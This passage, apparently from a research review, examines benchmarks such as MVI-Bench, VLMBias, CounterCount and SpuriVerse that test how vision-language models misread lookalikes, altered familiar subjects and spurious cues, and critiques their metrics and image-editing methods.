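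PVFH-Bench would not detect this side effect, because a model that rejects every question would get a perfect score on the benchmark's position and size questions, as it would on those in Confusion QA. Adding a question about whether the newspaper is in the upper or lower half of the image would expose such a model, because the image does contain a newspaper.

### Results for newer models

None of the ten models in PVFH-Bench is among the strongest of late 2026, and the available evidence about newer models is less specific. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of an Anthropic report from April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.0% on a test of honesty about false premises. The summary does not indicate that the test used images, so the scores may be weak evidence of how these models handle lookalikes.

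The Decoder describes a test in which researchers asked models 200 questions about images they had not supplied. The models often described visual details despite this false premise, and some newer versions did so more often than older ones.

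## Keeping the question and changing the image

A model can accept a false premise without misidentifying anything, so errors on PVFH-Bench and Confusion QA are hard to interpret. Researchers can avoid this by asking a neutral question and changing only the picture. Suppose a model correctly says that a dog in a photograph has four legs. Researchers then edit in a fifth leg, and the model still answers "four". The question assumed nothing false and stayed the same, so its wording cannot explain the error.

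Three benchmarks keep the question the same and change the image. MVI-Bench pairs ordinary scenes with similar ones that are easy to misread, VLMBias changes one feature of a familiar subject, and SpuriVerse adds or removes a cue that may have misled a model. Models did much worse on the misleading images in all three, but it is less clear how often they misidentified the object.

### Stools that look like mushrooms

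For *MVI-Bench*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 624 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair look very similar and share a four-option question, but one contains something easy to misread, such as stools that look like mushrooms. At least one wrong option fits the misreading.

The misleading pictures fall into six categories. Two concern what an object is, one concerns its material, and three concern spatial relationships. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the 18 models, first on the normal pictures and then on the misleading ones.

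| What a model may confuse | GPT-5 Chat | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object with a lookalike | 83.8 → 70.5 | 90.5 → 67.6 | 90.5 → 76.2 |
| An object with a picture of one | 84.1 → 70.1 | 79.4 → 64.5 | 81.3 → 69.2 |
| One material with another | 84.5 → 59.2 | 81.0 → 66.0 | 84.5 → 51.5 |
| An object with its reflection | 85.6 → 70.2 | 86.5 → 54.8 | 91.3 → 50.0 |
| A partly hidden object with something else | 69.5 → 51.4 | 78.1 → 65.7 | 75.2 → 41.0 |
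| An illusion with the real arrangement | 90.0 → 61.0 | 91.0 → 58.0 | 87.0 → 61.0 |

Of the categories, the lookalikes most resemble those in This-Is-My-Img, although here the objects are not one person's belongings. Models handled them better than most of the other categories, but the best score on the misleading lookalikes was Qwen2-VL-72B's 76.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.5% to 54.3%. Confusing an object with a picture of one is also a misidentification. Chen and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that braked because its perception system mistook objects on a billboard for real ones.

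Across all six categories, GPT-5 Chat scored highest on the misleading pictures, at 63.8%, and Molmo-7B scored lowest, at 37.7%. Four people given five seconds per question averaged 98.2%, so the pictures are not hard for people to read.

The scores do not show how many errors were misidentifications, because Chen and colleagues do not report how often models chose the option that fits the misreading.

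### Measuring the drop

To compare models, Chen and colleagues express the drop as a share of the accuracy on normal pictures:

MVI-Sensitivity = |A_n − A_m| / A_n

where A_n is the accuracy on normal pictures and A_m the accuracy on misleading ones. GPT-4.1 scored 86.67% and 73.33% on the lookalikes, so its sensitivity was (86.67 − 73.33) / 86.67, or 15.4%. Over all categories, sensitivity ranged from 20.8% for GPT-4.1 to 48.7% for Molmo-7B. For people it was 1.6%.

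A lower sensitivity is meant to indicate a more robust model, but a less accurate model can have the lower sensitivity. On partly hidden objects, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 55.2%, a sensitivity of 9.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 78.1% to 65.7%, a sensitivity of 15.9%. Flash is more robust by this measure, although Pro was right more often on both kinds of picture.

The formula also counts only the net change in correct answers. In about 4% of cases, models got the misleading picture right and the normal one wrong. If a model gets 80 of 100 normal pictures right and 60 of their misleading counterparts, its sensitivity is 25%. But if four of those 60 are pairs in which it got the normal picture wrong, then it failed on the misleading picture in 24 of the 80 pairs where it got the normal one right, or 30%.

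The choice of pictures made the drops larger. Chen and colleagues first ran two small models, InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on the original 789 pairs. They then discarded 165 of the pairs on which both models had been right about both pictures, leaving 624. InternVL3-2B's sensitivity on the remaining pairs is 47.7%. Restoring the discarded pairs would lower this to about 35%. Other models probably answered many of those pairs correctly too.

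### Perception or reasoning

A model can make an error in perception, by failing to extract the relevant detail from the image, or in the reasoning that follows. Chen and colleagues looked for evidence of both kinds of error.

Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a written description of each picture along with the picture itself. Qwen scored 46.0% on the misleading pictures with or without its own descriptions, and 53.9% with descriptions by GPT-4.1. They conclude that better perception makes a model more robust. But a description can also identify the objects. If GPT-4.1 wrote "mushroom-shaped stools", Qwen only had to copy the answer. GPT-4.1's descriptions also closed less than half of the gap between the two models, since GPT-4.1 scored 62.8% by itself.

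A larger language model also helped. Chen and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5-VL that they describe as sharing the same vision encoder. Accuracy on misleading pictures rose from 41.5% with 3 billion parameters to 57.2% with 72 billion. If the encoder really was the same, it passed on enough detail for the larger model to answer many questions that the smaller one got wrong, so those errors must have arisen after the encoder.

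Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. The table gives accuracy on misleading pictures without reasoning and then with it.

| Model | Lookalikes | Materials | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL-VL2-8B | 57.1 → 49.5 | 45.6 → 54.4 | 49.2 → 48.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B and its reasoning version | 76.2 → 61.9 | 51.5 → 60.2 | 58.2 → 51.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9 → 64.8 | 55.3 → 65.0 | 52.1 → 63.1 |
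| GPT-5 | 70.5 → 67.6 | 59.2 → 67.0 | 63.8 → 64.4 |

Reasoning helped all four models with materials, where examining gloss and texture one at a time may be useful. With lookalikes, it clearly hurt the two open models and changed the results for Gemini and GPT-5 by only three pictures each. This may be because the models reason from their first description of the scene. If a model first describes stools as mushrooms, further reasoning about mushrooms will not correct the mistake.

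One published example shows how a model can stop relying on the picture. Asked how many balloons a girl was holding, SAIL-VL2 answered "six" without reasoning. With reasoning, it counted the five colours mentioned in a description of the balloons and answered "five".

### A fifth leg and a fourth stripe

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes VLMBias, a benchmark first released in 2025 that tests whether models count what is in a picture or rely on memorized facts about the subject. The researchers used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals, so that birds had three and mammals had five. They also used image generators to alter car and shoe logos, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They changed pictures of flags and board games with code. For each picture, they asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal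 have?"

Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17.05% accuracy. The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct and the percentage that matched the familiar but wrong answer.

| Subject | Change | Correct | Familiar answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12 | 94.14 |
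| Logos | A changed number of stripes, points or similar elements | 6.13 | 92.98 |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26 | 93.45 |
| Optical illusions | Half altered to reverse the answer | 50.87 | 49.05 |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44 | 43.45 |
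| Average | | 17.05 | 75.70 |

About 91% of the wrong answers were the familiar answer. The average accuracy is slightly inflated because half of the illusions were unaltered. Accuracy on the altered illusions alone was 23.74%, and using that figure would lower the overall average to about 13%. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so parts of the test are hard for people too.

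The perfect score on unaltered pictures does not show that the models can count, because a model that recognises a dog can answer "four" without looking at its legs. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, found a similar weakness when they replaced pictures of ordinary scenes with random noise. Models still answered the common-sense questions about those scenes correctly more than 95% of the time on average.

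Familiar answers on altered pictures are better evidence, but they are not conclusive either. A model that counts the legs of a five-legged dog but misses one will also answer "four". A picture of a three-legged dog separates the two explanations, because missing a leg would then give "two". A model that still answers "four" is probably relying on the usual number of legs for a dog.

The grids test a different shortcut, because they have no familiar version. The number of circles or tally marks in a cell depends on its distance from the edge, except in the one cell that the question is about. Over half of the wrong answers gave the number that the pattern predicts for that cell. A model may have extended the pattern without checking the cell, or it may have misidentified the cell and read a neighbouring one, which often contains the predicted number.

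### Telling models to look carefully

In the original version of *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), telling models to rely only on the image or to double-check their answers raised accuracy by at most about two points. Showing them examples of animals with extra legs did not help, and some models' responses questioned whether the examples were valid.

Models often answered without much checking. The reasoning model o3 used no reasoning on 36.1% of the questions. When Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini tools for cropping and zooming, it used them on 29.66% of the questions, and its accuracy rose only from 23.18% to 25.08%. Across the reasoning models, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. Models may reason longest about the pictures they find hardest, so the fall doesn't prove that long reasoning lowers accuracy.

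Changing the picture again had a much larger effect. Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from the photographs and redrew the other pictures to look less like the familiar subject. Making the subject harder to recognise weakened the shortcut, and the share of familiar answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%, but the models still did not count reliably. Average accuracy rose to 38.14%, and about half of the lost familiar answers became other wrong answers, whose share rose from 7.25% to 26.74%.

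### Where scores stand in 2026

Models released in 2026 still make these errors. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, on 554 pairs of generated pictures. One picture in each pair shows the usual number of some part, and the other shows a different number, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the usual pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the alterations are easy to see.

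Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the usual pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma-4-31B scored highest on the altered pictures, at 64.6%. Average scores were similar when models had to give the number themselves instead of choosing among four options.

These results also help to distinguish recall from miscounting. The familiar number made up 77% of the errors, compared with about a third if models had guessed evenly among the three wrong options. Models gave the familiar number 64% to 67% of the time when the edit had removed parts and 22% to 36% of the time when it had added them. Overlooking a leg cannot explain the answer "four" for a three-legged dog, so the errors on removed parts are good evidence that models rely on prior knowledge.

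Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off for the main test, which probably lowered the scores somewhat. Switching it on for four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points. Warning all 16 models that some pictures had unrealistic counts raised their average accuracy by 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

VLMBias itself remains hard. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reran four of its counting tasks on 14 models, and accuracy on the animals was 3.6%. Flipping the pictures and renaming the subjects raised this to 22.2%. Even with both changes, the models still gave the familiar answer 58.9% of the time across the four tasks.

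Other tests from 2026 found drops of similar size. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared original and altered pictures of objects, clothing and medical scans. GPT-5's score fell from 78.3% to 46.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 70.7% to 46.6%. However, the prompts drew attention to what is normally true before asking the question, which may have contributed to the errors. On the 1,004 questions about illusions and anomalies in *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), the best of more than 20 models scored 69.2%, about 24 points below people.

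The most recent results come from web agents, models that carry out tasks in a browser. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on tasks that depended on a chart. Replacing the chart with a misleading version, with everything else unchanged, reduced average success from 77.4% to 43.2%. None of these tests covers the strongest models available in December 2026, which may do better.

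### Details that reach the model but not the answer

The altered pictures also give evidence on whether errors arise in perception. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision encoders, and it was right 95.26% of the time on the leg-counting task. They conclude that the encoders capture enough detail and that knowledge in the language model may override it. However, if the extra legs came with traces of editing, the classifier could have detected those traces without detecting the legs.

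Alzahrani and colleagues found signs of the same problem in how models use the picture. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly, its attention to the parts it had to count was 35.2% higher than when it was wrong. For Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 19.6%. They then artificially increased attention to those parts without adding information to the picture. Accuracy rose by an average of only 3.3 points across 14 open models, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each. The models had evidently received some detail they were not using, but this accounts for a small part of the gap.

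Recognising the subject seems to trigger the shortcut. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, presumably because it made the parrot harder to recognise.

Sun and colleagues gave models crops and enlargements of the relevant detail, which improved the results of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but had weak or negative effects on several open models. If a model still gives the familiar answer when shown an enlarged view of the altered part, poor resolution is unlikely to be the cause.

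Perception therefore seems to matter more for lookalikes, where a better description helped and extra reasoning mostly did not. With altered familiar subjects, some errors arise after perception, when a model has the relevant detail but answers from prior knowledge. The two kinds of error are hard to separate, because a model that recognises a dog may not process its legs in enough detail to count them.

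### Cues behind GPT-4o's own mistakes

MVI-Bench and VLMBias start from pictures that researchers expected to be misleading. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly on existing benchmarks. GPT-4o itself picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading cue might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. In one example, a model might say the weather is rainy because someone is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is visible.

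To test whether the cue caused the error, Yang and colleagues generated ten pictures with it and ten without. The question and the correct answer stayed the same, so it was sunny in all 20 pictures, but only half contained an umbrella. They kept a cue if it lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 cues, each with its original picture and the ten generated pictures that contain the cue, for a total of 1,364 questions.

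Some cues may have passed by chance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly on each picture, with or without the cue, and its answers are independent. It would get at least three more right without the cue than with it about 13% of the time. With three such models, the chance that at least one would do so is about 35%. The risk is lower for questions that models nearly always get right or nearly always get wrong, and the human review had already removed many unlikely cues.

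Visually prominent objects were the most common kind of cue (37.1%), followed by objects that usually appear together (33.1%). None of the 15 models scored above 35.0% on the original pictures, while random guessing would give 40.7%. GPT-4o scored 17.3%, as expected, because the pictures came from its own errors. The other models' scores show that the same pictures also mislead models that played no part in choosing them. On the generated pictures with the cue, the best score was 50.5%.

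Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training it further on generated pictures for some of the cues, and tested it on original pictures with other cues. Its accuracy on the test pictures rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. When they added ordinary questions to the training, it scored 64.8% on the test pictures and 74.5% on ordinary questions.

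They suggest that the model learned to avoid shortcuts in general, and that ordinary questions became harder because shortcuts normally help. But every generated training picture contained a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, so the model may have learned only to avoid the most obvious answer, which would also raise one score and lower the other. Testing the trained model on the generated pictures without the cue would help to decide between these explanations. The model should do well if it uses the whole scene and badly if it avoids the obvious answer.

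### What a changed picture can prove

A wrong answer that fits a shortcut is only indirect evidence that the model used it. Dancette and colleagues found that models answered "tennis" when a picture contained a racket, but they did not remove the racket to see whether the answer changed. Image changes allow this comparison:

effect of the cue = accuracy without the cue − accuracy with the cue

If a cue in the image changes while the question, the correct answer and the rest of the image stay the same, any difference in accuracy must come from the cue. PVFH-Bench changes the question and leaves the image alone, so it shows that a false premise affects the answer but cannot show which part of the image a model relied on.

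In practice, the rest of the picture rarely stays the same. Yang and colleagues generated the pictures with and without the umbrella from two separate descriptions, so the person and the street could differ as well. Using ten pictures of each kind averages out random differences, but not those that regularly appear with the cue. For example, an image generator may draw darker skies whenever a description mentions an umbrella.

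Editing can leave traces in a picture. In MVI-Bench, people had edited 76% of the normal pictures, usually to remove the misleading element, while 81% of the misleading pictures were unedited photographs. Removing an element may also simplify the scene, so part of the drop could come from clutter in the misleading pictures. VLMBias has a different problem, because image generators share the bias the test is meant to measure. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi logo with five rings, it often drew the usual four. The team rejected unclear pictures by hand.

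To test how much such traces matter, researchers could use a control edit in which the same generator redraws one of the dog's legs without adding or removing any. If models still answered correctly, the editing alone would not explain their errors on the five-legged dog.

### Which object did the model mean?

Most VLMBias pictures have one obvious subject. A model that answers that a five-legged dog has four legs has almost certainly recognized the dog, so its error is about the dog's features. The test shows that models rely on a shortcut, but not that they mistake one object for another.

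Even a correct answer can hide a misidentification. In one MVI-Bench picture, two books overlap next to a receipt, and the question is how many books there are. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered "two", but when Chen and colleagues covered the receipt, the answer changed. The model had apparently counted the two books as one and the receipt as another. It also answered "two" on the matching normal picture, which shows only one book, so accuracy alone would suggest that the misleading picture was easier.

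Covering the receipt worked because it tested one object's influence on the answer. A similar edit could show which mug a personalised model is describing. Suppose again that sks is on a book, a colleague's mug is on a tray, and the model outputs "a tray" when asked what sks is on. An editor replaces the tray with a plate. The correct answer is still "a book", but if the model now outputs "a plate", it is describing what is under the colleague's mug.

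That could still be a binding error rather than a misidentification. Replacing the colleague's mug with a vase while leaving the tray in place would help distinguish the two errors. If the model had mistaken the colleague's mug for sks, it would no longer have a lookalike to confuse with sks and should answer "a book" more often. It might still answer "a tray" if it instead gives sks the location of whatever is next to it.
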